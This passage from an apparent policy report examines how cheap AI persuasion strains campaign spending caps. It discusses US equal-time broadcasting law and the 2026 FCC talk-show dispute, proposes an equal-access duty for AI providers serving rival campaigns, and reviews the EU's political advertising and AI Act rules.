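Routine inflation adjustments can make this worse. In 2023, British ministers raised the party limit from £30,000 to £54,010 per seat to offset inflation since 2000. That was reasonable for leaflets and office rent, but it let parties spend more on persuasion just as AI began to make persuasion cheaper.

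Cheaper persuasion may change the effect of the smallest spending limits most. A British supporter who campaigns independently for or against a parliamentary candidate may spend £700. That pays for 175 conversations at £4 each, or 1,750 at 40p. A few dozen enthusiasts, each within the law, could talk to more voters than the official campaign. If they planned this together, the law would treat their spending as joint, but a regulator would have to discover the coordination.

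### What the cap doesn't count

In Avis and colleagues' model, candidates who have reached the spending cap can keep spending through informal channels that it doesn't cover. The cap still restrains them because the model assumes these channels are less effective than normal campaigning, but AI could make that assumption false.

Volunteer labour is the largest exemption from spending caps. It made sense when a volunteer could knock on perhaps 20 doors in an evening, but a volunteer who knows how to run AI agents could hold thousands of conversations in the same time. Canada's exemption excludes self-employed people who normally charge for the service they're giving away, so a freelance engineer who built a candidate's chatbot for free would be making a contribution, while an engineer employed by an AI company could do the same work in the evenings without making one.

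Capping campaign spending but not unpaid organisation can help groups with many committed members, as it did in Brazil. In *Special Interest Trade-offs*, Cammett, Novaes and Tuñón studied Republicanos, a party linked to the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God. Only about 1% of Brazilians belonged to the church, but it had 6,756 branches and many committed members. Lower spending caps made the party more likely to run candidates for mayor and to win. Where the caps were in place, it did better at polling stations near a church branch. Republicanos benefited as an outsider, but a governing party with a large membership could benefit in the same way. AI might weaken that advantage by giving a candidate without members some of the same capacity, or strengthen it by making each member far more productive.

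Tools built before the regulated period are harder to judge. British and Canadian rules count spending mainly by when a campaign uses something, not when it paid for it, so a party can't avoid the cap just by buying its AI early. But if a party spends £2 million on post-training a model two years before an election and uses it for fundraising, answering members' questions and talking to voters, someone has to decide how much of that money counts as election spending. Even the full amount would be only 6% of the party's national limit. The model's conversations in the meantime don't count towards the candidate's limit at all, although the model may have learned from them which arguments work.

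Campaign finance rules partly cover donated computing. A British campaign that received £50,000 of free cloud computing would have to count its market value, and Canadian companies may not give anything to federal campaigns. But since 2022, free help in Britain has counted as a candidate's spending only if the candidate or their agent directed, authorised or encouraged its use. British law also exempts computing equipment that a supporter bought mainly for personal use and lends for free. That exemption was presumably meant for home computers and printers, but a good gaming computer can now run an open-weight model that talks to voters continuously.

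### Possible repairs

Counting every AI service at market value would close some of these gaps. The regulator could use the provider's list price and require campaigns to include a share of the cost of any post-training. This would stop a favoured candidate from hiding a £50,000 gift, but the cap would still limit persuasion less than it used to. If the market price of an AI conversation is 40p, a campaign that reports every conversation accurately can still hold ten times as many as before. To restore the cap's old effect, the legislature would have to lower it, which would leave less for leaflets, offices and other things that haven't become cheaper and that a little-known challenger may need.

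Britain's Parliament is rewriting election law, but most of the argument has been about where money comes from. The Representation of the People Bill was in committee in the House of Lords in late November 2026, and the government had tabled almost 300 amendments to it (Picton and Hawley, *Loose ends*, 2026). The Electoral Commission welcomed the bill but wanted stronger rules on political finance. In September, MPs considered changes including a ban on donations in cryptoassets (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). Proposals to cap donations didn't get a hearing (Barber, *Andy Burnham warned of ‘major missed opportunities’ as government refuses to hear*, 2026).

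One proposal comes closer to addressing persuasive AI. UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* would extend Britain's long-standing ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services such as YouTube. The Lords had not yet considered it. The amendment covers advertisements that accompany video or audio, so it wouldn't stop a campaign from holding text conversations with voters. It might encourage such conversations, since parties would have to spend their advertising money on something else.

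A legislature could instead limit the number of automated contacts. This would work whatever each contact cost and would equalise reach, which usually varies more between campaigns than the quality of their models. In the House race example, if the incumbent holds 30,000 conversations with a two-point effect and the principal holds 6,000 with a 1.5-point effect, the incumbent wins 600 votes and the principal 90, a gap of 510. A limit of 6,000 conversations each would cut the gap to 30.

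The limit would have to be generous, though, or it would repeat the problem that Scalia described. A famous incumbent with 500 volunteers can do without AI callers much more easily than the principal can. The limit would also need a workable definition of a contact. If it counted conversations that voters start, a campaign that had reached the limit would have to turn away people who had questions for the candidate. Excluding those conversations would help the candidate with the most visited website, who will often be the incumbent.

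Regulators already oversee some of the ways campaigns contact voters. British campaigns generally need people's consent before they send marketing texts or make automated marketing calls, and the data protection regulator treats political messages as marketing. In Canada, campaigns that hire firms to call voters during an election must register with the telecommunications regulator, and the scripts and recordings must be kept. These rules don't set a maximum number of calls, and the Canadian registry doesn't cover texts, but they show that a regulator can monitor campaign contacts. A consent rule also disadvantages challengers, because a party that has spent years collecting permissions can contact far more people than a newcomer can.

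Public funding would let poorer candidates spend more without requiring anyone to campaign less. Who benefits depends on how the money is allocated and when it is paid. Brazil allocates public money and free airtime according to parties' past results, which favours those that have already won. Canada repays 60% of a candidate's election expenses, but only after the election and only if they receive at least 10% of the vote, so a challenger has to find the money first. An equal grant paid before the election would avoid these problems.

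In French departmental elections, candidates in places above a certain population face a spending limit and can have campaign costs reimbursed. Incumbents were much less likely to win re-election in places just above the threshold than in places just below it. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of reimbursement, and similar rules made no significant difference in French municipal elections.

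If the incumbent still had $600,000, the principal had $300,000, and each received another $300,000 from the state, the incumbent's chance would fall from 75% to 69%. Larger equal grants would bring it closer to 60%, but never below, as long as the incumbent's AI remained 1.5 times as effective. To bring it below 60%, the principal would need a model as good as the incumbent's, which she could buy with public money only if a provider were willing to sell it to her.

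## Equal time in broadcasting, and an equal-access rule for AI

A US television station that sells the incumbent an advertisement must also be willing to sell the school principal a comparable one. AI providers have no similar duty. An equal-access rule would require a provider that serves one campaign to offer its rivals the same service on the same terms. Broadcasting law is the obvious model, but in 2026 it was also the subject of a bitter dispute over whether a government was using it against its critics.

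### What broadcasters owe candidates

The main duty is in section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. If a station lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime, it must give equal opportunities to all other candidates for the same office. During a primary, this means the candidates for the same party's nomination. People call this the equal-time rule, but it requires comparable time and placement, not identical airtime, according to guidance for television stations from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses broadcasters. A station that gave one candidate three minutes in prime time couldn't make up for it by giving a rival three minutes at 3 a.m.

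Rivals get the time for free if the first candidate did. Otherwise they have to pay too, so a challenger with no money gains nothing from the incumbent's advertisements. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) describes a recent example of free time. Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, and NBC complied with the rule by offering equal time to Donald Trump.

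Because a station can't edit what candidates say, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that the station isn't liable if a candidate libels someone on air.

In the same year, Congress exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, some documentaries and live coverage of news events. According to the Free Speech Center's *Equal Time Rule*, the aim was to spare broadcasters the impossible task of giving free time to every minor candidate. The exemptions didn't clearly cover debates, so Congress had to suspend the rule in 1960 to let John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon debate on television. In 1975 the FCC decided that debates and candidates' press conferences could count as news events. That decision helps incumbents, because a president's press conference is more newsworthy than a little-known challenger's.

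Section 315 doesn't oblige a station to carry any candidates, but section 312(a)(7) lets the FCC revoke the licence of a station that wilfully or repeatedly refuses reasonable access to federal candidates. The leading case on access to the airwaves arose after the three big networks refused, in December 1979, to sell half an hour to the campaign of Jimmy Carter, then the sitting president. The Supreme Court upheld the duty to provide access in 1981, ruling in the campaign's favour.

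Stations must also follow price rules, which the FCC's *Political Programming Fact Sheet* explains protect candidates from unfairly high rates near the end of a campaign and from paying different rates than their opponents. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a station may charge a candidate no more than the "lowest unit charge", which is the rate its most favoured commercial advertiser pays for the same kind of slot. The rule gives a candidate who buys one slot the same rate as a car company that buys a thousand, but it doesn't cover super PACs.

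The FCC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Equal opportunities* (2010), requires a candidate who wants equal time to ask for it within a week of an opponent's first appearance. The station must record the appearance in a public file but doesn't have to contact her, so she needs someone to watch television or check the file. The rule also forbids contracts that let one candidate broadcast to the exclusion of the others, while campaign finance law has no such ban for AI.

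People often confuse these duties with the fairness doctrine, a 1949 FCC policy that required stations to cover controversial public issues and include contrasting views. The doctrine let stations choose the speakers, and the FCC abandoned it in 1987. The equal-opportunities requirement applies to candidates rather than issues, comes from a statute and is still in force.

### Why radio and not newspapers

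In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court gave access duties a firm legal basis by unanimously upholding the fairness doctrine and the related right of reply. The case began in 1964, when a small Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack by a preacher, Billy James Hargis, on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose who got a licence. The justices reasoned that it could therefore require licence holders to share their frequencies, and that the rights of listeners mattered more than those of broadcasters.

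Five years later, the Court unanimously refused to extend this to newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for Florida's legislature, wanted the *Miami Herald* to print his replies to its hostile editorials, as a 1913 state law required. His lawyers argued that most cities now had only one newspaper, so a candidate whom that paper attacked had nowhere else to answer. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger set out that argument at length but held that the government can't tell editors what to print. He added that a right of reply might backfire, because editors who had to give space to every candidate they criticised might find it safer to avoid controversy.

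The distinction is based on the government's role in handing out spectrum, and many lawyers think technology has undermined it. According to the FCC's guidance, the equal-time rule doesn't cover cable channels or streaming, so the same interview can trigger the rule on a local station but not on YouTube.

AI providers look more like newspapers than broadcasters, because they don't use public frequencies and anyone may start a competitor. Very few can afford to train a frontier model, but the Court struck down Florida's law even though starting a big newspaper was expensive. The best precedent for a duty on AI companies may be cable television. In 1997 the Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law that made cable operators carry local stations. An operator physically controlled what reached a household, and the law didn't depend on what the stations said. A provider with the only good persuasion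 model would have some of that power, but the comparison is fairly weak today because several frontier models and many open-weight ones are available.

### What *Moody* suggests for AI

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a Florida law that barred large social media platforms from removing political candidates, and a Texas law that barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and ranks posts for a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views. She left open whether services such as direct messaging deserve the same protection.

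The answer therefore differs between a provider's own chatbot and a model it rents to a candidate. The provider has trained its own chatbot to respond in a certain way when a voter asks about the House race, and a law requiring equally favourable descriptions of both candidates would look much like Florida's right of reply. But when the principal rents a model for her own chatbot, the words go out under her name. Nobody would think the provider had endorsed her housing plan, just as nobody would blame a phone company for her calls.

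Providers could object that they build their values into the model and that deciding what it may be used for is an editorial choice. But in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that when a company leaves decisions to an AI, the link to a person's speech may become too weak for full constitutional protection. She was writing about content moderation and didn't settle the point.

Custom work is harder to compel. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she opposed. A provider could compare itself to the designer if the law made its engineers post-train a model for a candidate they disliked. It would have a much weaker case for refusing to give that candidate a standard service it already sells to an opponent.

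Even without a new law, a campaign could argue that AI providers are common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve everyone on reasonable terms. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2021 that some digital platforms might qualify. The Republican National Committee made this argument against Google in 2022. It claimed that Gmail sent nearly all the committee's emails to spam at the end of each month, when fundraising appeals bring in the most money, and that California's common-carrier law forbade this. A federal judge rejected the claim in 2023 and found that federal law protected Google's spam filtering. An amended complaint failed in 2024.

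An AI provider would be an even less natural common carrier than Gmail, because traditional carriers offer to serve everybody and AI providers publish long lists of uses they don't allow. This test is somewhat circular, since a company can escape the duty to serve everyone by announcing that it doesn't. A legislature could impose the duty by statute, but the constitutional objections would remain.

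### What airtime was worth in Brazil

An access rule is worthwhile only if access changes votes. Some of the best evidence comes from Brazil, where parties can't buy television advertisements and the law gives them free airtime.

In elections for governor, the division of this time changes between rounds. In the first round, most of it is divided according to the number of seats each candidate's coalition holds in the national Chamber of Deputies. If nobody wins a majority, the top two candidates go to a runoff a few weeks later and get equal time. *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes*, a 2011 article by the economists Bernardo da Silveira and João de Mello, used this change as a natural experiment. The two candidates and their records are the same in both rounds but their airtime differs, so if television matters, a candidate who had less time in the first round should do better in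 the runoff. The article found a large effect. The comparison is imperfect because people who voted for eliminated candidates have to choose again, and they may favour the runner-up for reasons unrelated to television.

Brazil's runoff gives candidates equal airtime, and so an equal chance to be seen by voters, but it doesn't give them equally talented advertising teams. The result therefore supports equalising audiences more directly than it supports equalising AI models.

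Brazil also shows how an access rule can protect those already in power. The share of airtime that goes to a candidate is:

share = e/n + (1 − e)·s

Here e is the part of the time that the law divides equally, n is the number of candidates, and s is the coalition's share of seats among them. The law originally divided a third equally. In a race with four candidates, a coalition with half the seats would then get 42% of the time and one with 5% of the seats would get 12%. In 2015 Congress cut the equal part to a tenth, which changes those shares to 48% and 7%. The deputies who voted for this were dividing future airtime according to their own seats. (The same law introduced the spending caps that made it harder for mayors to win re-election, so it didn't help incumbents in every way.)

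Parties with more seats get more airtime, which can win them more votes and then more seats. A sitting governor can also gain airtime by offering jobs to small parties that join the coalition and contribute their minutes.

Candidates can overcome a disadvantage in airtime. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, Geraldo Alckmin had more than five minutes in each block of advertising and won less than 5% of the vote, while Jair Bolsonaro won with eight seconds. Bolsonaro also reached voters through his huge social media following and the constant news coverage he got after a man stabbed him at a rally. A rule that equalises only one channel may matter less when voters get their news from several.

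### The 2026 dispute over talk shows

In January 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau warned stations that talk shows weren't automatically exempt from the equal-time rule. The industry had relied on a 2006 decision that treated the interviews on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno* as genuine news. The bureau said the decision applied only to that programme, and that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption. It added that a programme "motivated by partisan purposes" would not qualify.

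Terry and Ugland report that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had already accused ABC's *The View* of hosting Democratic candidates without offering Republicans equal time. The daytime show's hosts often attack President Trump. In February, soon after the Texas Democrat James Talarico appeared on the show, Carr confirmed that the FCC was investigating it. Talarico was then running in a Democratic primary, so only the other Democrats in that race could claim equal time.

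Carr's position has a serious case behind it. A talk show that invited only one party's candidates for months would do what Congress wrote section 315 to prevent, and it shouldn't be exempt just because it calls itself news. David Bozell, president of the conservative Media Research Center, told NewsBusters that broadcasters agreed to provide equal time in exchange for free use of the public airwaves. Also, FCC staff made the 2006 decision, not the commissioners.

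But the way the FCC applied the rule is hard to defend. ABC points out that the FCC ruled in 2002 that *The View* was a genuine news programme (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). The FCC also addressed its January notice to television and left out talk radio. NewscastStudio's *FCC’s selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026) argues that the legal standard is the same for radio, where many programmes have a similar format and also interview candidates. The law firm alert *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026) concludes that the guidance would seem to apply equally to radio. Since the best-known radio hosts are conservatives, warning only television put most of the pressure on the president's critics.

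Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, argued that the law hadn't changed, because the commissioners hadn't voted on anything. In *Gomez on Latest FCC Effort to Pressure Broadcasters and Chill Speech* (2026), she called the notice an escalation of a campaign "to censor and control speech".

Stations began pulling back from candidate interviews before any ruling. The communications lawyer Skall (2026), in *The FCC and the “Equal Opportunities” Rule*, links Carr's remarks to the last-minute cancellation of a Talarico interview on CBS's *The Late Show* in February. FindLaw recounts that the show's host, Stephen Colbert, accused CBS of giving in to political pressure. Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reports that *The View* began booking fewer candidates the same month. ABC's lawyers told a court that the show had stopped hosting candidates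 by the months before the election. The network also put Jimmy Kimmel's interview with Talarico on YouTube instead of television.

Burger predicted this effect in *Tornillo*. The rule was meant to get more candidates on air, but it gave stations a reason to have none. Talarico won his Senate race anyway, and he was famous enough for people to look for his interviews online. A little-known challenger would have found it harder to make up for a lost booking.

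In April, shortly after Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over a joke, the FCC ordered the network's eight stations to apply for licence renewal years early. It said it was investigating discrimination in the diversity programmes of Disney, ABC's owner. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) notes that the FCC hadn't ordered an early renewal in more than half a century. Disney sued, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for speech. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences.

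The FCC says the ruling is wrong and expects to win the case. The judge also refused to issue a broader order against informal threats because ABC hadn't specified what those threats might be (Associated Press, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, 2026). Her decision, which came three weeks after the election, concerns the licence review and doesn't settle whether *The View* is exempt from equal time. Still, it is strong evidence that the people enforcing the rule were also trying to punish a critic.

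The equal-time rule has two features that a hostile regulator can use against broadcasters. Its news exemption depends on a programme's motives, which the regulator can always question. The same agency also controls licences, so a station may avoid a dispute over a single interview even if it is confident of winning. An AI rule that copied either feature would give an incumbent government a new way to pressure providers.

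### Building an equal-access rule for AI

No legislature appears to have proposed a law that requires AI providers to treat rival campaigns equally. The closest proposals are more general. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who weren't writing about campaigns, have argued that companies controlling key parts of the AI industry should have to serve customers without discrimination, and that governments should build public alternatives. The rule proposed below is this report's own. It borrows most of its parts from broadcasting and changes those that worked badly in 2026.

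The duty should fall on providers of frontier models, because a challenger who is denied a weaker model can easily find another. It shouldn't fall on partisan firms that sell campaign tools. A company founded to help progressives has a good claim to choose its clients, and making it serve conservatives would defeat its purpose. But a provider could evade the rule by giving a special model to a Democratic texting firm and leaving that firm to turn Republicans away. To prevent this, a provider that gives one party's vendor better terms should have to offer the same terms to the other party's vendors and to candidates directly.

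The equal-access duty would begin when a provider gives a candidate, a party or someone working for them anything it doesn't offer to the public, such as a discount, a higher usage limit, custom post-training, early access to a model or an exception to its usage policy. A deal with a government office should also trigger the duty if the office will use the model to talk to voters shortly before an election. Neither trigger depends on anyone's motives. An ordinary account on public terms shouldn't trigger the duty, because rivals can already get one.

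**Who qualifies.** Limited airtime makes it hard for broadcasters to include minor candidates. Ten minutes each for the 61 candidates on California's 2026 ballot for governor would fill more than ten hours of television. AI is much easier to share. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid to run their model, 30,000 conversations for each candidate would cost about $92,000 in total. An AI rule could therefore include everyone on the ballot and wouldn't need a news exemption to limit the number of candidates. It would need identity checks, or a fraudster could register as a candidate to get permission for mass messaging.

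Primary challengers should qualify as soon as they file. Since an incumbent may have negotiated good terms long before anyone decided to run, a new candidate should be able to claim any terms her rivals still have, however old. This drops broadcasting's one-week deadline for requesting equal time, which suits a single television appearance better than a year-long contract.

**What must match.** It isn't enough to offer rivals "the model", because a provider can favour a campaign in many small ways.

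| Term | What rivals get | How a provider could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same version, including any post-training the provider did | Updating one campaign's version first |
| Price | The lowest price any rival pays, even for a small order | Hiding a discount in another contract |
| Volume | The same right to buy capacity at busy times | Slowing one campaign's service in the last week |
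| Exceptions | The same permissions under the usage policy | Approving each request "individually" |
| Support | The same access to engineers and advice | Lending staff informally |
| Timing | Access within two days of asking | Long reviews of the second request |

The price rule comes from the lowest unit charge and would give a small campaign the same bulk discount as a big one. If a provider gave the incumbent a model for free, giving rivals the same deal might be a second illegal contribution, so the remedy should be to make the incumbent pay instead.

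Broadcasting's ban on censorship shouldn't apply in full to AI. A provider has to be able to stop a campaign's chatbot from giving voters the wrong polling date. The provider should apply the same restrictions to every candidate, and the campaign should be liable for what its chatbot says.

An equal-access rule could hurt challengers. They may have more reason than incumbents to experiment with AI, and a challenger who worked out a new use with a provider wouldn't want the provider to hand it to her opponent. The rule should cover only what the provider contributes. Prompts, voter data and anything the campaign built itself would stay private.

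An equal-access rule needs a remedy that works before polling day, because a fine after the election can't restore lost votes. The provider should have to publish each special arrangement within 24 hours, naming the campaign, the model, the price and the exception, and notify rival campaigns. If a rival asked for the same terms, the provider would have two days to supply them or withdraw them from the first campaign. If the terms still differed, the rival could go straight to a judge, who would decide within three days, considering only whether the terms matched. The provider would have to prove that they did, because it has the contracts.

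This would keep the decision away from a commission that may lack a quorum or answer to the president. Judges have politics too, and many are political appointees, but they don't control a provider's licence. They would also have a narrow question to answer, because comparing two price lists is much easier than deciding whether a talk show host interviewed a candidate out of genuine interest.

In the United States, the duty to match a standard service would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, though this is far from certain. Compulsory post-training would be less likely to survive. The law could account for this by letting the provider withdraw custom work from everyone.

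### An exception eight weeks before a vote

Suppose a country with 10 million voters is about to elect its parliament. A leading AI provider doesn't let campaigns use its model for automated persuasion. Eight weeks before the vote, the governing party asks for an exception so it can talk to voters about a pension reform and correct what it calls false rumours. The provider, which has a large government contract up for renewal, agrees.

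The governing party has a long contact list and holds 50,000 conversations a week. The opposition's list is shorter and would allow 30,000 a week. The parties talk to different voters. Each conversation initially adds two percentage points to the voter's chance of voting for the party that held it. This effect halves every four weeks, roughly in line with the studies that measured people again after about a month.

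Without an equal-access rule, the opposition hears about the exception from a journalist in the fourth week. When it contacts the provider, the provider replies that it considers every application on its merits and asks for more details. The table shows how much the delay would matter.

| When the opposition gets access | Votes it gains | Governing party's lead from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4,330 |
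| One week before the vote | 550 | 3,780 |
| Four weeks before the vote | 1,730 | 2,600 |
| Two days after the governing party | 2,550 | 1,780 |

Under the rule, the exception appears on a public register the next day, the opposition applies at once, and the provider has two days to decide. The provider might argue that the governing party has a special need to explain its own reform. The judge would reject this argument because the opposition needs to answer those explanations, and the only question is whether both parties are offered the same terms.

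Because persuasion fades, a late remedy helps more than its timing suggests. An opposition that gets access halfway through the campaign loses about a third of its possible gain, not half. But if access arrives only in the last week, it loses almost four-fifths, and a normal lawsuit would take far longer than seven weeks.

Even with quick access, the governing party keeps a lead of 1,780 votes. Fewer than 50 of these come from the two-day delay, and the rest from the party's longer contact list. All these numbers are tiny, at most 0.04% of the country's 10 million voters, but the exception could decide a few very close seats.

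### Refusing everyone or paying for everyone

The provider could also comply by withdrawing the exception. If it did so after two days, the governing party would keep a lead of only about 70 votes, far less than under equal access. Equal refusal keeps the lead small because it stops the party with the longer list from using that list with AI. It is also cheap and much easier to defend in court than a duty to serve.

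The calculation leaves out what campaigns would use in place of a frontier model. If nobody can rent one, the governing party still has its paid canvassers, press office and perhaps engineers who can run an open-weight model. Equal refusal protects a challenger such as the school principal from a better-equipped opponent, but it also takes away her cheapest substitute for staff. Equal refusal works best for exceptions that would mainly help a campaign with a very large contact list, such as permission for mass automated calls, and worst for everyday help with research, writing and answering voters' questions.

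Section 315 lets broadcasters turn away candidates as long as they turn all of them away, while section 312(a)(7) doesn't. An AI law would also have to either allow this or require providers to serve every candidate. A duty to serve would protect the principal from a provider that decided campaigns weren't worth the trouble, which is roughly what *The View* seems to have decided. But it would also force companies to take part in politics against their will, so it would be harder to justify than a duty to treat customers alike.

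Public funding avoids that problem, because the state pays for access and no particular company has to provide it. Britain already does something similar by letting every candidate for Parliament send one leaflet to the district's voters without paying postage. An AI version could give each candidate on the ballot a fixed credit to spend with any willing provider. The credit is also this report's own proposal, but the idea of letting people direct public campaign money is older. Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed in 2002 that every voter should get $50 to give to candidates. Seattle has tried a version since 2017, giving each resident four $25 vouchers. A 2022 study by Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonan found that the number of candidates rose by 86% compared with other cities and that incumbents did much worse. The evidence comes from only one city, but it suggests that public money can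 help challengers.

Most of the money would go toward finding people willing to talk to the AI. Running 30,000 conversations for each of two candidates in all 435 House districts would cost about $1.3 million at five cents per conversation. Recruiting people would raise the total to about $96 million, at the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid. A legislature that paid only for the models would therefore change very little. The principal would benefit more from a current list of voters who had agreed to hear from candidates, or from a free message to every household inviting people to talk to her chatbot.

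The credit should be equal, because a formula based on seats or past votes would repeat Brazil's mistake. The state also shouldn't supply the model, because a challenger who used it would give the incumbent's officials some control over her main tool, and perhaps a record of every conversation she had with voters. Public AI does have serious supporters, and a model without shareholders could make campaigns less dependent on a few companies.

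## What disclosure rules reveal

The school principal can demand the incumbent's terms only if she knows what they are. Disclosure rules could give her that information, but many of the rules written for AI so far require disclosing to voters that they are talking to a machine, which is of little use to her.

Suppose the incumbent in the imaginary House race gets a specially trained model at a discount and uses it to text undecided voters. A law could require disclosure to the voters, the public or a regulator.

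| Who learns | What they learn | What it shows about unequal access |
|---|---|---|
| The voter | An AI is writing these messages | Nothing, since the principal's chatbot has the same label |
| The public | Who paid, how much, and which voters they targeted | Differences in spending and reach |
| The regulator | Which models each campaign has, and on what terms | Differences in models, prices and permissions |

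A label telling voters that they are talking to an AI may help them decide whether to continue, but the label is the same whether the campaign uses a frontier model with custom post-training or a free model on a laptop. Finding out whether one campaign has better access requires comparing records from both.

### Europe's advertising law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) creates records of this kind for political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers online and offline messages that parties and candidates pay for or produce themselves, as well as other advertising designed to influence a vote or a law.

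Each advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor and, where relevant, the election. A longer notice gives the cost, whether the money was public or private, and, where feasible, how many people saw the advertisement. If the advertiser used personal data to choose the audience online, the notice must also describe the targeted groups and any use of AI to target or deliver the advertisement. The notice doesn't have to mention that an AI wrote the text.

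The regulation also limits targeting. A campaign may use personal data to target online advertisements only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even then, it may not profile them using sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. This should stop a governing party from targeting advertisements with tax or benefit records. But parties may write to their own members and subscribers without this consent, which helps a party that has spent years building a mailing list more than it helps a new one.

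The EU is also building a public archive that will keep each online political advertisement for seven years. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The Commission has not yet announced a date for the first full version.

The regulation requires firms that sell political advertising services to keep records of what they charged, and it lets rival candidates, journalists and researchers request them. This right to request records may be the most useful part of the regulation for a challenger. If an AI texting firm charged the governing party half as much as the opposition, the records could show it.

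However, a firm has up to a month to answer, and it may give a price range to protect its commercial interests. A challenger who asked four weeks before an election might not get an answer until polling day. An answer of "between €50,000 and €100,000" could hide a twofold difference in price. The records wouldn't show a refusal to serve her, because firms don't invoice customers they turn away. Regulators have stronger powers, and can make larger firms answer within 48 hours in the last month before an election.

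It is less clear how the regulation applies to AI conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) that it doesn't govern chatbots. But the regulation covers political messages sent "by any means", so it seems to cover a chatbot that texts voters on a party's behalf. A provider that only rents out the underlying model, however, could argue that it supplies an ancillary service, which the regulation exempts.

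### When Google and Meta stopped selling political ads

Much of the advertising that the archive was supposed to record disappeared before the archive opened. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU, according to Euronews (2025), and Meta followed in July 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Bressanelli and Bernardi's *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (2026) reports that Google objected that the definition of political advertising covered too many issues to identify reliably at scale, and that some people doubt this was beyond a company with Google's resources.

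In Hungary, the withdrawal seems to have hurt the government more than its challengers. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) estimates that Fidesz, government agencies and their allies spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta ads in the first nine months of 2025. This was 87% of political ad spending on those platforms in Hungary, so the opposition had much less to lose.

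Fidesz tried to replace the advertisements with volunteers. It organised about 60,000 supporters in a private Facebook group, Fight Club, to share and comment on its posts, but Political Capital found that this extended its reach only modestly. Candidates for Magyar's party, Tisza, had fewer followers but got twice as many reactions. *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (Telex, 2026) reports that analysts saw the online balance of power shift dramatically after the platforms changed their policies. Some people had feared that the withdrawal would make campaigning harder for the opposition (University of Technology Sydney (UTS), 2026), but journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz judged its overall effect positive.

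These are observers' judgements, and Tisza was gaining support for many other reasons. Some advertisers also got around the bans. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 political advertisements for five AI-generated videos in the 50 days before the election. Meta kept removing them, but in 96% of cases the page had published the same material again by the next day. Researchers reported 15 advertisements to Google that were largely identical to ones Meta had removed, and Google took down none of them. According to DW, videos that Fidesz had paid for stayed up on YouTube under labels such as "Jobs and Education". Most of the advertisers who got around the bans supported the government, so weak enforcement restored some of the advantage Fidesz had lost.

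Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the withdrawal of political advertising helped Germany's far-right AfD. The party accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election. The two big centre parties each spent about five times as much, and the Greens about ten times. When advertising stopped, the AfD still had a large audience for its emotionally charged posts.

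The AfD was also a challenger in Saxony-Anhalt, the state whose September 2026 election prompted the article. But so were the Greens, who lost the paid advertising they had used heavily. The withdrawal therefore seems to have hurt those who relied on paid advertising, whether or not they were in office, and helped those who already had a following. There is no controlled comparison for either country.

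Campaigns adapted quickly. The campaigners in three German states interviewed for *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) had moved money into events, regional newspapers and posters. Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more posters than at the previous election. But many campaigners missed being able to advertise only to people in a candidate's own district. A little-known local challenger like the principal would probably miss this most, because she has neither a large following nor a party to put up her posters.

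### The AI Act's election category

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, comes closer to showing regulators which systems are available to campaigns. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the result of an election or how people vote. Bressanelli and Bernardi explain that the category leaves out tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. The category would therefore include a chatbot that texts voters for a party, but not a program that schedules the party's volunteers.

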